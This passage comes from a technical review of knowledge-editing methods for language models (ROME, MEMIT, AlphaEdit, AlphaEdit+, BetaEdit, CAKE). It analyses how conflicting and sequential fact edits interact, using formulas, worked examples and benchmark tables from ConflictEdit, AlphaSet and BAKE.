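The factors that affect the result are mostly incidental. A duplicate edit pulls the average towards its object, as with Paris. A longer residual also has more influence. If the Paris target were at +3 and the Nice target at −1, the batch would move the output from 0 to +0.95, towards Paris. A residual's length depends on the model and the optimiser, because it reflects how far gradient descent moved the vector to make the object likely. The editor uses random text beginnings to compute keys and values, so running it again with different beginnings could even change the answer when the two objects are nearly tied.

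Other editors that solve for a whole batch can have the same problem. In the form that Sugawara and Okada use, AlphaEdit's update gives the same average when there are no earlier edits, with a replaced by kᵀPk / β. P is the matrix that projects keys onto the directions AlphaEdit may change, and β is a constant that limits the size of the update. The projection protects existing knowledge, but it does not help the editor choose between two new objects. Sugawara and Okada leave conflicting edits from different parties to future work.

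### How far a later edit replaces an earlier one

The best evidence on edits in a sequence comes from ConflictEdit, where Li and colleagues included coverage edits as a reference for the harder cases that involve logical rules. In the example of Marie's husband, o₁, o₂ and o₃ are Pierre, Jacques and Louis. They introduced two measures for such pairs of edits.

The Conflict Score is the share of cases in which o₃ is likelier than o₂ after both edits. The Conflict Magnitude measures how much of o₂'s probability the second edit removed. If p₁(o₂) is its probability after the first edit and p₂(o₂) its probability after the second, then

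Conflict Magnitude = (p₁(o₂) − p₂(o₂)) / p₁(o₂)

Suppose the first edit gives "Jacques" a probability of 80%, and the second lowers it to 20% and gives "Louis" 60%. The pair passes the Conflict Score test, and its Conflict Magnitude is 75%. A magnitude of 100% would mean that the second edit had reduced the probability of "Jacques" to zero, and a negative magnitude would mean that the edit had increased that probability.

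Li and colleagues averaged the results over each edit's own prompt and a set of rewordings, so the scores in the table reflect both efficacy and generalisation. For comparison, the table includes the success rate of a single edit that changes the original object directly to the final one.

| Model | Editor | Single edit (%) | Conflict Score (%) | Conflict Magnitude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 82.56 | 78.88 | 70.86 |
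| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 98.40 | 91.04 | 60.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.96 | 99.76 | 96.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 79.24 | 83.88 | 32.29 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.90 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 100.0 | 95.88 | 82.41 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 99.80 | 94.25 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 99.64 | 88.91 |

ROME comes close to the full replacement that the derivation predicts for it. On both models, the later object is more likely than the earlier one in almost every case, and 3% to 6% of the earlier object's probability remains. MEMIT does nearly as well on GPT-J. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the later object is more likely in 84% of cases, but about two thirds of the earlier object's probability remains.

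A small a would explain both of MEMIT's weak results on GPT-2 XL. The fraction a / (1 + a) sets how far a single edit moves the output, and it is also the share of the earlier target's weight that the next edit removes. An editor that often fails at single edits should therefore also be poor at erasing earlier ones. This explanation is only plausible, because Li and colleagues did not measure a, and probabilities do not change in proportion to the layer's output.

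MEND needs another explanation because it does not solve for keys and values. Its single edits almost always succeed on both models, but its second edits leave 18% to 40% of the earlier object's probability. This may be partly because the first edit has already moved the weights away from those that MEND's auxiliary networks were fitted to. Li and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's lower scores on GPT-2 XL to its poor generalisation.

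MEMIT's Conflict Score on GPT-2 XL is higher than its success rate with single edits, but the two measures use different comparisons. A single edit has to overcome the original object, which the model learned in training. The Conflict Score measures only whether o₃ is likelier than o₂, which a weak edit has just installed. A model that still answers "Pierre" passes as long as "Louis" is likelier than "Jacques". A high Conflict Score therefore does not show that the model gives the latest answer. Neither does a high Conflict Magnitude, because o₂ can lose probability to any other word.

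Zheng and colleagues count edits as conflicting only if they are made in the same round, because they say a later edit overwrites an earlier one, "naturally resolving the conflict". In these results, the later edit's object almost always ends up more likely than the earlier one's for ROME, and for fine-tuning and MEMIT on GPT-J. This is less reliable for MEND on both models, and for fine-tuning and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where the earlier object remains more likely in 4% to 21% of cases.

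The remark is too strong if it means that the old answer disappears. Even MEMIT on GPT-J leaves 11% of the earlier object's probability, and a model that samples its answers can still produce that object occasionally. The remark is most likely to hold when the second edit directly follows the first, the editor is strong on the model being edited, and only the top answer matters. It may fail for editors with a history term, which penalises changes to the output for previously edited keys. It also doesn't mean that a second edit can undo the first, since restoring the original object may leave other damage.

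### Two conflicting descriptions of one subject

All of these tests use short facts and models from 2019 and 2021. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test with longer texts and a newer model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. Its editor, also called FABLE, inserts whole passages. It first writes individual facts into layers 4 to 6, using questions and answers generated from the passage, then adjusts layer 7 so that the model can reproduce the whole text.

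To test conflicting edits, Wang and colleagues built 100 samples by hand, each with two different descriptions of the same subject, and had the model learn both. They compared the results with those from their ordinary, non-conflicting benchmark.

| Measure (%) | Without conflict | With conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the target passage (ROUGE-L) | 97.78 | 93.04 |
| Key phrases recalled in answers to detailed questions | 53.31 | 49.62 |
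| Share of the correct detailed answer covered, in order | 61.78 | 56.39 |

All three scores fell by about 4 to 5 points. Wang and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that writing the facts first gives some protection against conflicts. The test can't establish that, because they ran no other editor on the conflicting samples. The conflicting and non-conflicting scores also come from different sets of texts, so part of the drop may have another cause. Two descriptions can differ without contradicting each other, for instance if one covers a person's education and the other her career. The scores also measure how well the model reproduces the target texts, not which description it follows where the two disagree.

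The drop might also be small because FABLE takes its key from the last token of the question rather than the last token of the subject. Two descriptions with different questions can then have different keys, so the averaging derived above would not fully apply. In a separate test without deliberate conflicts, Wang and colleagues moved the key to the subject's last token, and recall of key phrases fell from 53.3% to 42.4%, a larger drop than in the conflict test. They suggest that facts with the same subject token may compete for one representation, but the question's last token also carries more context, which could explain some of the difference.

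## Editors that protect earlier edits or separate overlapping ones

MEMIT's plain formula does not protect facts inserted earlier, so the Nice edit can overwrite the Paris edit. The list's owner wants this when the later edit is a deliberate correction, but thousands of later edits about other people can also gradually degrade the facts already inserted. Newer editors protect earlier edits by penalising changes at their keys, or by giving overlapping edits separate parts of the weights. The penalty also makes inserted facts harder to correct.

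### AlphaEdit's projection and history term

AlphaEdit starts from the keys of existing knowledge, K₀, which Fang and colleagues estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the existing keys point that way. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and build a matrix P that projects onto the rest. The editor then adds ΔP to the weights W instead of Δ. If PK₀ = 0, the edited layer returns (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so its output for existing knowledge doesn't change. P depends only on the model, so the editor computes it once.

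Since the projection covers existing knowledge, the editor only has to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K − M‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

- The first term is the error on the new edits, with keys K and values M.
- The second is the history term, in which Kₚ holds the keys of all previous edits.
- The third keeps the weight change small. This λ has a different role from the λ in MEMIT's C.

Fang and colleagues derive the history term from the error on the old edits, ‖(W + ΔP)Kₚ − Mₚ‖². They assume that those edits succeeded, so WKₚ = Mₚ and the term reduces to ‖ΔPKₚ‖². The editor then needs to store only the sum KₚKₚᵀ, not the object each edit installed. If an earlier edit fell short of its target, the term penalizes changes to the output that edit produced.

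### What the history term does to a correction

Suppose the Paris edit is in the history when the Nice edit arrives. Both use Clara's key, k, which for simplicity has length 1 and lies within the directions that P allows. Let r be the new residual and δ the change in the layer's output for k. The smallest weight change that produces δ has squared norm ‖δ‖², so the objective becomes

‖δ − r‖² + ‖δ‖² + λ‖δ‖²

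The history term moves the minimum from δ = r / (1 + λ) to δ = r / (2 + λ). With λ = 0.2, the Nice edit closes 45% of the gap instead of 83%.

Each earlier edit with the same key adds another penalty, even if it changed a different relation. After n such edits, a new edit with that key moves the output by r / (1 + n + λ). In the family list, edits 3, 4 and 5 all use Clara's key, so if the owner applies the list in order, edit 6, the move to Nice, closes only 24% of its gap. The change of father and the accidental duplicate both contribute to this shortfall.

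In the one-number example from the previous section, the output starts at 0, with Paris at +1 and Nice at −1. With λ = 0.2, the Paris edit moves the output to 0.83, and the Nice edit brings it back to exactly 0. That is also what batch editing gives, and the match is not a coincidence. Let Aₜ = λI + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ, let W₀ be the original matrix, and let Dₜ be the total weight change after t edits. Each history-aware update is the current residual times kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹. Multiplying the new total by Aₜ gives

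DₜAₜ = Dₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − W₀kₜ)kₜᵀ

The right-hand side adds one term per edit, so the final total is the same as for a single batch. For fixed keys and values in one layer, the order of the edits no longer matters. With the history term, the editor again averages conflicting edits instead of overwriting earlier ones with later ones.

As with MEMIT, editing several layers should bring the output closer to its target. AlphaEdit edits five layers on LLaMA3. If each layer's change reached the last of these layers unaltered, about 29% of the gap would remain after the Nice edit, compared with 5% without the history term. Fang and colleagues' main test provides little evidence on any of this, because CounterFact rarely edits one subject twice.

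### When keys overlap only partly

*AlphaEdit+* gives the general result for a new edit whose key has cosine s with one earlier key. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the share of the residual left after the edit is

λ(λ + 1) / ((λ + 1)² − s²)

With λ = 0.2, this is 0.24 / (1.44 − s²), which gives 17% at s = 0, 30% at s = 0.8 and 55% at s = 1. The 55% is the correction worked out above. The history term hinders a new edit very little when s is below about 0.5.

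Overlap with existing knowledge is more serious, because the projection removes part of the key before the editor uses it. For a single edit with no history, minimising the objective gives

Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (λ + ‖Pk‖²)

The published version of this update has an extra λ in the numerator, which doesn't fit the lemma that follows it. The correct version leaves a share λ / (λ + ‖Pk‖²) of the residual. If s is the overlap with existing knowledge, then ‖Pk‖² is roughly 1 − s², and the share left is

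λ / (λ + 1 − s²)

With λ = 0.1, that is 9% at s = 0 and 22% at s = 0.8. At s = 1 the edit has no effect, because P removes the whole key. The approximation is optimistic, because s compares the new key with only the closest existing key, while P removes every direction in the span of the existing keys. A new key can therefore have a modest cosine with each existing key and still lose most of its length.

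A third lemma concerns two edits in one batch, one with a much longer residual. If their keys overlap, the longer residual also shifts the other edit. For example, let λ = 0.2 and s = 0.8, with both keys of length 1 and unaffected by the projection. The first edit's remaining error is then 30% of its own residual minus 20% of the second's. If the second residual is four times as long and points the opposite way, the first edit ends up 10% further from its target than before the update.

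These effects also appeared in real edits. Liu, Zhang and colleagues grouped AlphaEdit's results by overlap with existing knowledge, and scores were an average of 11.8% lower in the group with the most overlap than in the group with the least. The corresponding drops were 10.6% for overlap with earlier edits and 5.8% for residual length.

### Three changes in AlphaEdit+

AlphaEdit+ responds to each lemma with one change.

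- **A looser projection.** The editor returns some of the discarded directions to P, one at a time, beginning with those that existing keys use least. It stops when another direction would barely lower the objective.
- **A weaker history term for overlapping keys.** Each earlier key gets the weight 1 − s, where s is its largest overlap with the new edits.
- **Gradual targets.** For the 20% of edits with the longest residuals, the editor first aims halfway between the old value and the new one, then moves the target towards the new value over at most ten rounds. It stops when the score on a validation set no longer improves, so the final target can fall short of the requested one.

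The second change matters most for a list of edits that includes corrections. At s = 1 the weight is zero, so the Nice edit proceeds as if the Paris edit were not in the history, and the earlier edit is less well preserved. The table applies the formulas with λ = 0.2. It shows how much of the new edit's residual remains and how far the output for the earlier key moves, both as shares of that residual.

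| Overlap s | Left, full history term | Earlier key's shift, full history term | Left, weight 1 − s | Earlier key's shift, weight 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 8% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 20% | 23% | 45% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 17% | 83% |

At s = 0.8, the new edit gains 7 points and the shift at the earlier key more than doubles. The trade-off is milder in the paper's main experiments, which multiply the whole history term by 100. An earlier key with an overlap of 0.8 still has a weight of 20 there, and the weight drops to 1 only at an overlap of 0.99, so the change mainly releases earlier keys that are almost identical to the new one.

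### The AlphaSet tests

Liu, Zhang and colleagues built three data sets, together called AlphaSet, to test editors on each of the three problems. AlphaSet1 includes 200 Wikipedia facts with reworded questions and altered answers, to test overlap with existing knowledge. AlphaSet2 includes 200 close rewordings of earlier edits. AlphaSet3 includes the 300 edits from CounterFact and zsRE with the longest residuals. The other four fifths of each set are random zsRE edits.

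The table shows efficacy on LLaMA3 under the stricter top-answer rule. The best of the other editors varies. PRUNE limits how sensitive the edited matrix becomes to small changes, KDE keeps new gradients perpendicular to those of earlier edits, and BLUE edits only the first and last of the usual layers.

| Data set | AlphaEdit (%) | Best other editor (%) | AlphaEdit+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSet1 | 87.75 | 91.21 (PRUNE) | 95.55 |
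| AlphaSet2 | 84.38 | 88.23 (KDE) | 92.54 |
| AlphaSet3 | 90.86 | 92.81 (BLUE) | 94.86 |
| zsRE | 91.81 | 93.12 (BLUE) | 95.27 |
| CounterFact | 92.50 | 94.31 (BLUE) | 96.75 |

AlphaEdit+ ranks first throughout, and its lead over AlphaEdit is largest where keys overlap most. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the gain on AlphaSet2 is smaller, from 81.34% to 83.98%. Removing any of its three changes lowered efficacy on the combined AlphaSet with LLaMA3, from 96.97% to 93.09% without the history weights, 93.79% without the looser projection and 90.50% without gradual targets. The gradual targets also account for most of the extra running time on GPT-2 XL, where AlphaEdit+ took 957 seconds, compared with 418 for AlphaEdit.

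In the published example from AlphaSet2, which appears to test conflicting edits, the second edit rewords the first and does not contradict it. The original question is "What is Karlite named after?", the reworded one is "After whom is Karlite named?", and both edits replace "Karl-Joseph Karl" with "Karl-Karl". The set may contain other kinds of pairs, but a higher score on pairs like this one doesn't show that the editor handles corrections well.

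The reported overlaps are also hard to reconcile with the make-up of the sets. The average overlap with earlier edits is 0.81 in AlphaSet2 and 0.62 in zsRE. Even if all 200 reworded edits in AlphaSet2 had an overlap of 1, its 800 random zsRE edits would have to average 0.76 for the set to reach 0.81. Something besides the rewordings must have raised the average, perhaps a different history of earlier edits.

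The comparison favours AlphaEdit+ in two ways. First, AlphaEdit+ uses a validation set made partly from paraphrases of the test edits, while the other editors need none. Second, the scores cover only the new edits, their paraphrases and neighbouring facts, so they don't measure the harm that the lower weights do to earlier edits when new ones displace them. The closest test to an ordinary correction uses facts from the RippleEdits benchmark that changed after the model's training data ended. Efficacy on LLaMA3 rose from 96.55% to 98.20% in that test, but the displaced answers came from training, not from earlier edits.

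### Separate subspaces for overlapping edits

An editor can also keep overlapping edits apart from the start. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Knowledge Editing in the Wild*, introduced CAKE, an editor that turns ordinary text into triples and enriches them with related facts and varied wordings. It then builds a graph that links any two triples it classes as conflicting. A colouring algorithm gives linked triples different colours, and each colour has its own subspace of the weights, perpendicular to the others. Triples that don't conflict can share a colour, so the editor needs far fewer subspaces than edits.

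On AKEW, a benchmark for editing from unstructured text, CAKE improved accuracy on LLaMA3 by 15.43% over the second-best method. It affected unrelated facts about as much as existing editors did. The accuracy gain comes from the whole system, including the richer triples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the colouring.

CAKE uses "conflict" to mean overlap, so two conflicting edits can both be true. Zhang and colleagues give "Paris is in France" and "Parisian culture emphasizes fashion" as a conflicting pair because the statements share an entity but pull the weights in different directions. If the graph joined all edits that share a subject, edits 3 to 6, which are all about Clara, would need four colours.

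Whether separation helps depends on what the model does with the shared key. If the subspaces divide up the input directions of one weight matrix, a question about Clara still produces a single key with a component in each subspace, so the changes add up. For her new father and her new home, adding the two residuals is better than averaging them because the output can carry both facts at full strength. For Paris and Nice, the sum of +1 and −1 is 0, the same as the average. CAKE may divide the weights in another way, but separating two contradictory edits would determine the answer only if something also chose between their subspaces.

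In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose a single training framework, CoRSA. It is meant to address knowledge conflict, poor generalisation and instability, which they name as reasons why editing fails in practice.

Other editors partly separate edits without a graph or a history term, by rescaling each edit's gradient using the running mean and variance of all the gradients so far. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that this rescaling, combined with a penalty on large changes, makes successive updates nearly perpendicular over a long sequence. They also found that early edits helped later ones, because the same later edits scored higher after the full sequence than when the editor started halfway through. Their proof assumes that edits are drawn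 independently from one distribution, so its result about typical pairs doesn't cover a correction, which someone makes in response to a particular earlier edit.

### BetaEdit and the limits of longer histories

Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's projection protects existing knowledge less well than it should in theory. In practice, K₀K₀ᵀ has no zero eigenvalues, so no direction is completely free of existing knowledge. AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero, so each edit slightly changes the output for existing keys. Over 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3-8B, this leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

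BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty for changing existing knowledge to the objective. It also extends the projection to the keys of earlier edits, recomputing the projection matrix P every 1,000 edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, applied one at a time, BetaEdit's efficacy was 73.2%, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored zero even though both had a history term.

Liu and colleagues also explain why a history term preserves a model's general abilities as well as its edits. They prove that the total weight change after a sequence of edits has a smaller norm with the history term than without it. The proof requires that no two updates point in opposing directions, or ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ ≥ 0, where ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. They exclude contradictory edits because these may cancel each other out and return the model to its original state.

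For two edits with the same key, this condition depends on the angle between their residuals. In the one-number example, the Paris residual (+1) and the Nice residual (−1.83) have opposite signs, so the pair violates the condition. An edit followed by its exact reversal always violates it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the edits most likely to occur when someone corrects a list.

BetaEdit's longer projection also obstructs corrections more than the history term does. After a recomputation, P keeps only directions with an eigenvalue below 0.02 in a matrix that includes kkᵀ for every earlier key, so ‖Pk‖² is below 0.02 for each of those keys. BetaEdit sets λ to 10, so a second edit with the same key would close less than 0.2% of its gap in any one layer, provided that the key hasn't shifted in the meantime. This follows from the published formula, but Liu and colleagues did not test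 it. An owner who waits until after the recomputation to correct Clara's city may therefore find that the edit does almost nothing.

They tested what happens when many edits share similar keys. They took the key at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", instead of at the subject's last token. The table gives efficacy on LLaMA3.

| Key taken at | History term | After 300 edits (%) | After 2,000 edits (%) |
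|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's last token | No | 79.7 | 0.0 |
| Subject's last token | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| Prompt's last token | No | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Prompt's last token | Yes | 54.7 | 0.0 |

When edits have distinct subjects, the history term keeps the model working at 2,000 edits, whereas without it the model is ruined. When keys overlap, the term still doubles efficacy at 300 edits, but the model has collapsed by 2,000. Liu and colleagues expect similar trouble when several edits concern one subject, though they cite Dong and colleagues for that case and did not test it themselves. Moving the key to the prompt's last token is therefore not a simple fix for shared subjects, because it can separate two facts about Clara but makes keys overlap for facts about different people whose prompts end in the same word.

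### The same key for a correction and for a compatible fact

Suppose that after the Paris edit, the owner makes one more edit, recording either Clara's move to Nice or her new father, George. The move should replace the Paris edit, while the new father should leave it intact. But both edits have the same key, and the history contains the same entry in both cases. With λ = 0.2 and a single layer, AlphaEdit closes 45% of the gap for either edit. AlphaEdit+, which gives the old key zero weight, closes 83% for either one. AlphaEdit therefore holds back the move too much, while AlphaEdit+ doesn't protect the Paris edit enough when the new father is added. No single weight suits both edits, because the formulas don't include the relation or specify which fact should give way.

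Edits with different keys raise the opposite problem. If one edit sets Anna's husband to David and another sets David's wife to Fiona, the two barely interfere with each other, so a history-aware editor should preserve both. If it does, the contradiction between them will last longer than with an editor that lets old edits fade.

An owner who knows that an edit is a correction can subtract kkᵀ from KₚKₚᵀ before applying it. With only the Paris edit in the history, this would let the Nice edit close 83% of its gap again. It works less well if the history also contains the edit about Clara's father, which adds a second copy of the key. Removing one copy leaves the Nice edit penalized, but removing both could let it overwrite George as well as Paris.

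## Testing edits that are linked by a logical rule

Removing a key from the history helps only when the correction and the old edit share that key. Edits 1 and 2 in the family list contradict each other but have different keys, because one is about Anna's husband and the other is about David's wife. ConflictEdit, which Li and colleagues built in 2023, is the main test of what a model outputs after such a pair of edits. In their results, ROME and MEMIT left the older edit in a reverse pair almost intact, while fine-tuning erased it along with much other knowledge.

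### How ConflictEdit builds a pair

Li and colleagues started from logical rules between Wikidata relations and collected an average of 50,000 sets of facts that fit each rule. They dropped sets that had numbers as objects or repeated an entity.

For composite edits, they also checked that the model knew the tied fact. They prompted it with the beginning of the fact, let it continue with its most likely tokens, and kept the set only if the continuation contained the right object. They ended up with 2,500 pairs for GPT-J and 2,000 for GPT-2 XL, which did worse on this check. There are 2,500 reverse edits for each model, since these need no tied fact.

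The last step was to sample new objects. One published pair starts from three facts: Philip Leakey's mother is Mary Leakey, her spouse is Louis Leakey, and Louis is Philip's father. The edits are

- e₁ = (Mary Leakey, spouse, Louis Leakey → Mary Campbell of Mamore)
- e₂ = (Philip Leakey, father, Mary Campbell of Mamore → Andres Ehin)

The tied fact is that Mary Leakey is Philip's mother. Edit e₁ changes Mary Leakey's spouse to Mary Campbell, who becomes Philip's father under the rule that a mother's spouse is the father. Edit e₂ then changes Philip's father to Andres Ehin, so Li and colleagues expect the model to name Andres Ehin as Mary Leakey's spouse. Sampling can produce implausible family relationships like these.

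The data files from Li and colleagues store the rule, the facts, the linked fact and the two edits in separate fields. Someone with their own pairs of linked edits could record them in the same format and test them the same way.

### Explicit and implicit scores

To compute the Conflict Score for linked pairs, Li and colleagues measure the probability of the new fact in two ways. Explicit mode uses the later edit's own prompt. Implicit mode uses a different prompt, where the model can give the new answer only by combining the later edit with other knowledge.

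| Pair | Old fact | New fact, explicit mode | New fact, implicit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse edit | Marie's husband is Jacques | Jacques's wife is Maurice | Maurice's husband is Jacques |
| Composite edit | *Hamlet* was written in French | Shakespeare wrote in German | *Hamlet* was written in German |

Only the new fact changes between the modes in the published definition, so explicit mode compares probabilities from two different prompts, such as "Maurice" after "Jacques's wife is" and "Jacques" after "Marie's husband is". If both edits succeed completely, both probabilities are close to 1 and either can be slightly higher. An editor that retains both contradictory edits should therefore score around 50%, so an explicit score near 50% doesn't mean that half the later edits failed.

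Composite edits have one more measure, Tied Fact Damage. If p₁ is the tied fact's probability after the first edit and p₂ its probability after the second, then

Tied Fact Damage = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

A value of 80% means that the later edit removed four fifths of the probability that "Hamlet" had as the answer to a question about Shakespeare's notable work. The measure doesn't count any effect of the earlier edit on the tied fact, because its baseline is the model after that edit.

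### Results for reverse edits

The table gives the results for GPT-J. The Conflict Magnitude is the share of the old fact's probability that the later edit removed.

| Editor | Explicit score (%) | Implicit score (%) | Conflict Magnitude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.60 | 4.16 | 97.20 |
| MEND | 88.92 | 6.40 | 60.72 |
| ROME | 56.84 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| MEMIT | 55.16 | 0.00 | −1.18 |

With ROME and MEMIT, the later edit did almost nothing to the old fact. The model still gives Jacques as Marie's husband with about the same probability as before, and MEMIT even raised it slightly. The explicit scores of 55% to 57% are what one would expect if both edits survived. On GPT-2 XL the pattern is the same, with implicit scores of 0.00% for ROME and 2.08% for MEMIT and magnitudes just below zero. (The paper's text names MEND and MEMIT as the editors that retain the old fact, but its numbers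 point to ROME and MEMIT.)

This happens because the two edits apply to different keys. The edit to Marie's husband changes the layer's output for "Marie", and the edit to Jacques's wife changes it for "Jacques". When the prompt is "Marie's husband is", the model looks up Marie's key, where the older edit is still in place. When the prompt is "Maurice's husband is", it looks up Maurice's key. Neither edit changed the output for that key, so the update doesn't link it to "Jacques", and the implicit score is zero.

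The outcome depends on which entity a question starts from. Li and colleagues introduce the problem with the question "Jacques is the husband of who?", but they don't score it in their implicit mode. ROME might well have answered it correctly, because the question starts from Jacques, whose key holds the newest edit.

An owner who applies edits 1 and 2 from the family list with MEMIT should therefore ask the model who Anna's husband is, who David's wife is, and who Fiona's husband is. The model will probably answer David to the first question and Fiona to the second, but its answer to the third will probably be the same as before the edits. A check that uses only the two edited prompts would find nothing wrong.

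Fine-tuning looks better because it removed 97% of the old fact's probability. Li and colleagues suggest that gradient-based editors are better at detecting the reverse relation because they train on the whole prompt rather than on a subject key, but the implicit score of 4.16% gives this explanation little support. A model that had correctly applied the change would have stopped naming Jacques as Marie's husband and started naming him as Maurice's. Fine-tuning mostly achieved the first of these. It may simply have trained the model to output "Maurice" after any prompt about a spouse, which would lower the probability of "Jacques" for both Marie and Maurice.

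### "A is B" and "B is A"

Li and colleagues link the zeros to a weakness that models have even without editing. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts for each word order, with 30 wordings of each fact. When the training sentences and the question both put the description first, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first and the question asked for the name from the description, it scored 0.0%. It also gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

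They saw a similar imbalance for real people, though they could not control the model's training data. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases. When given the names of those parents, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Models that show the reversal curse can reverse a sentence that appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns how they store facts. A later controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), traces the problem to the order of words in training rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists the reversal curse among the fundamental failures of current models. It also lists the inability to combine facts that a model knows separately,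 which affects composite edits.

### Results for composite edits

The table again gives results for GPT-J.

| Editor | Explicit score (%) | Implicit score (%) | Conflict Magnitude (%) | Tied Fact Damage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.68 | 88.92 | 88.98 | 89.97 |
| MEND | 83.04 | 73.52 | 63.99 | 42.95 |
| ROME | 77.60 | 29.24 | 39.27 | 81.02 |
| MEMIT | 75.48 | 49.28 | 28.78 | 64.51 |

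When a logical rule links two edits, the later one affects the older one to some extent. The *Hamlet* example shows where the inference fails when the editor is ROME or MEMIT.

1. Before any edit, the model answers "English" for both *Hamlet* and Shakespeare, and names *Hamlet* as Shakespeare's notable work.
2. The *Hamlet* edit writes "French" under the key for "Hamlet". By the rule, Shakespeare should now write in French too, but his key is unchanged and the model still answers "English". The chain has already broken once.
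3. The Shakespeare edit, written as French → German, puts "German" under the key for "Shakespeare". That the model never answered "French" makes no difference, since the editor ignores the old object.
4. Asked what language *Hamlet* was written in, the model looks up the key for "Hamlet" and finds "French". To answer "German", it would have to recall the author, look up his language and carry it back to the play. The sentence can be completed without any of these steps.
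5. Asked for Shakespeare's notable work, the model looks up the key that the Shakespeare edit has just changed, and may no longer answer "Hamlet".

The last step would explain much of the damage to tied facts. In both of Li and colleagues' examples, the tied fact has the same subject as the later edit. In one, the tied fact is Shakespeare's notable work and the later edit changes his language. In the other, the tied fact is Philip Leakey's mother and the later edit changes his father. ROME and MEMIT use one key for facts that share a subject, so the later edit disturbs the tied fact, which connects it to the earlier edit. Duan and colleagues found that these editors also damage compatible edits about one person. The tied fact is similar, except that it has not been edited.

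The keys may also explain why the later edit weakens the old fact more in composite pairs than in reverse pairs. The two subjects in a composite pair are related in the real world. Mary Leakey and Philip Leakey, for example, share a surname, so their keys come from the same final token and probably overlap. In a reverse pair, the later edit's subject is the new object sampled for the earlier edit, so it would rarely resemble the earlier edit's subject. Li and colleagues did not measure the keys, so this is a guess.

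Fine-tuning has the highest implicit score on GPT-J, 88.92%, and also the highest tied-fact damage. It removed 89% of the probability of a fact that should have changed and 90% of the probability of one that should have stayed. That looks more like general damage than reasoning from a rule. The prompts "Shakespeare wrote in" and "*Hamlet* was written in" are also similar, so training on one could raise the probability of "German" on the other even if the model had learned no connection between them. Asking about the language of *Don Quixote* after the same two edits would help separate these explanations, but ConflictEdit has no such control.

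On GPT-J, MEND combines a fairly high implicit score with the lowest damage, 43%. Its advantage is less clear on GPT-2 XL, where it scored 81.35% but removed 72% of the tied fact. MEMIT had the lowest damage on GPT-2 XL, 25%, but that figure may be low only because its edits did little, since it left the old fact intact (a magnitude of −1.50%) and often fails at single edits on that model.

### What the scores leave open

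The convention of treating the later edit as correct may not suit a list compiled from several sources, because the list might not be in order of reliability.

The composite answers need a further assumption because the rule works in only one direction. It lets the model infer the language of an author from the language of *Hamlet*. To infer the language of *Hamlet* from "Shakespeare wrote in German", the model must also assume that he wrote in only one language. Similarly, an edit that makes Andres Ehin the father of Philip Leakey does not make him Mary Leakey's spouse unless every father is married to the child's mother. A model that keeps both edits may be using a weaker but more accurate rule, and it would still fail the test.

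As with coverage edits, the scores are relative, so a model can pass in implicit mode while still giving the original answer, such as "English" for *Hamlet*. The scores also come from prompts that the model completes directly, so they don't measure how a model does when it works through a question in several steps.

Finally, both models date from 2021 or earlier, and larger, better-trained ones might connect an edit to its consequences more often. Newer tests provide some evidence on this, but none repeats the full design with two contradictory edits.

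### Reverse questions on newer models

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested whether a model edited with a fact in one direction can also recall it in the reverse direction. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England instead of France, the model should answer "Paris" when asked "What is the capital of England?" Their benchmark, BAKE, scores the model's top answer. They kept only cases where the model had originally answered the reverse question with the old fact, here "London", so every reverse score was zero before editing. The results now include LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3.

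A reversed question is a fair test of an edit only if the edited fact supports its answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names does not always give a valid inverse. Kafka wrote many books, so "Kafka has written" has no single right completion. For such relations, Xu and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question instead.

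The table shows results for LLaMA-3 8B on relations that allow both kinds of question. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, with worked examples, without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Edited direction (%) | Reverse, open question (%) | Reverse, yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| MEMIT | 97.72 | 0.19 | 28.88 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 |
| IKE | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 |

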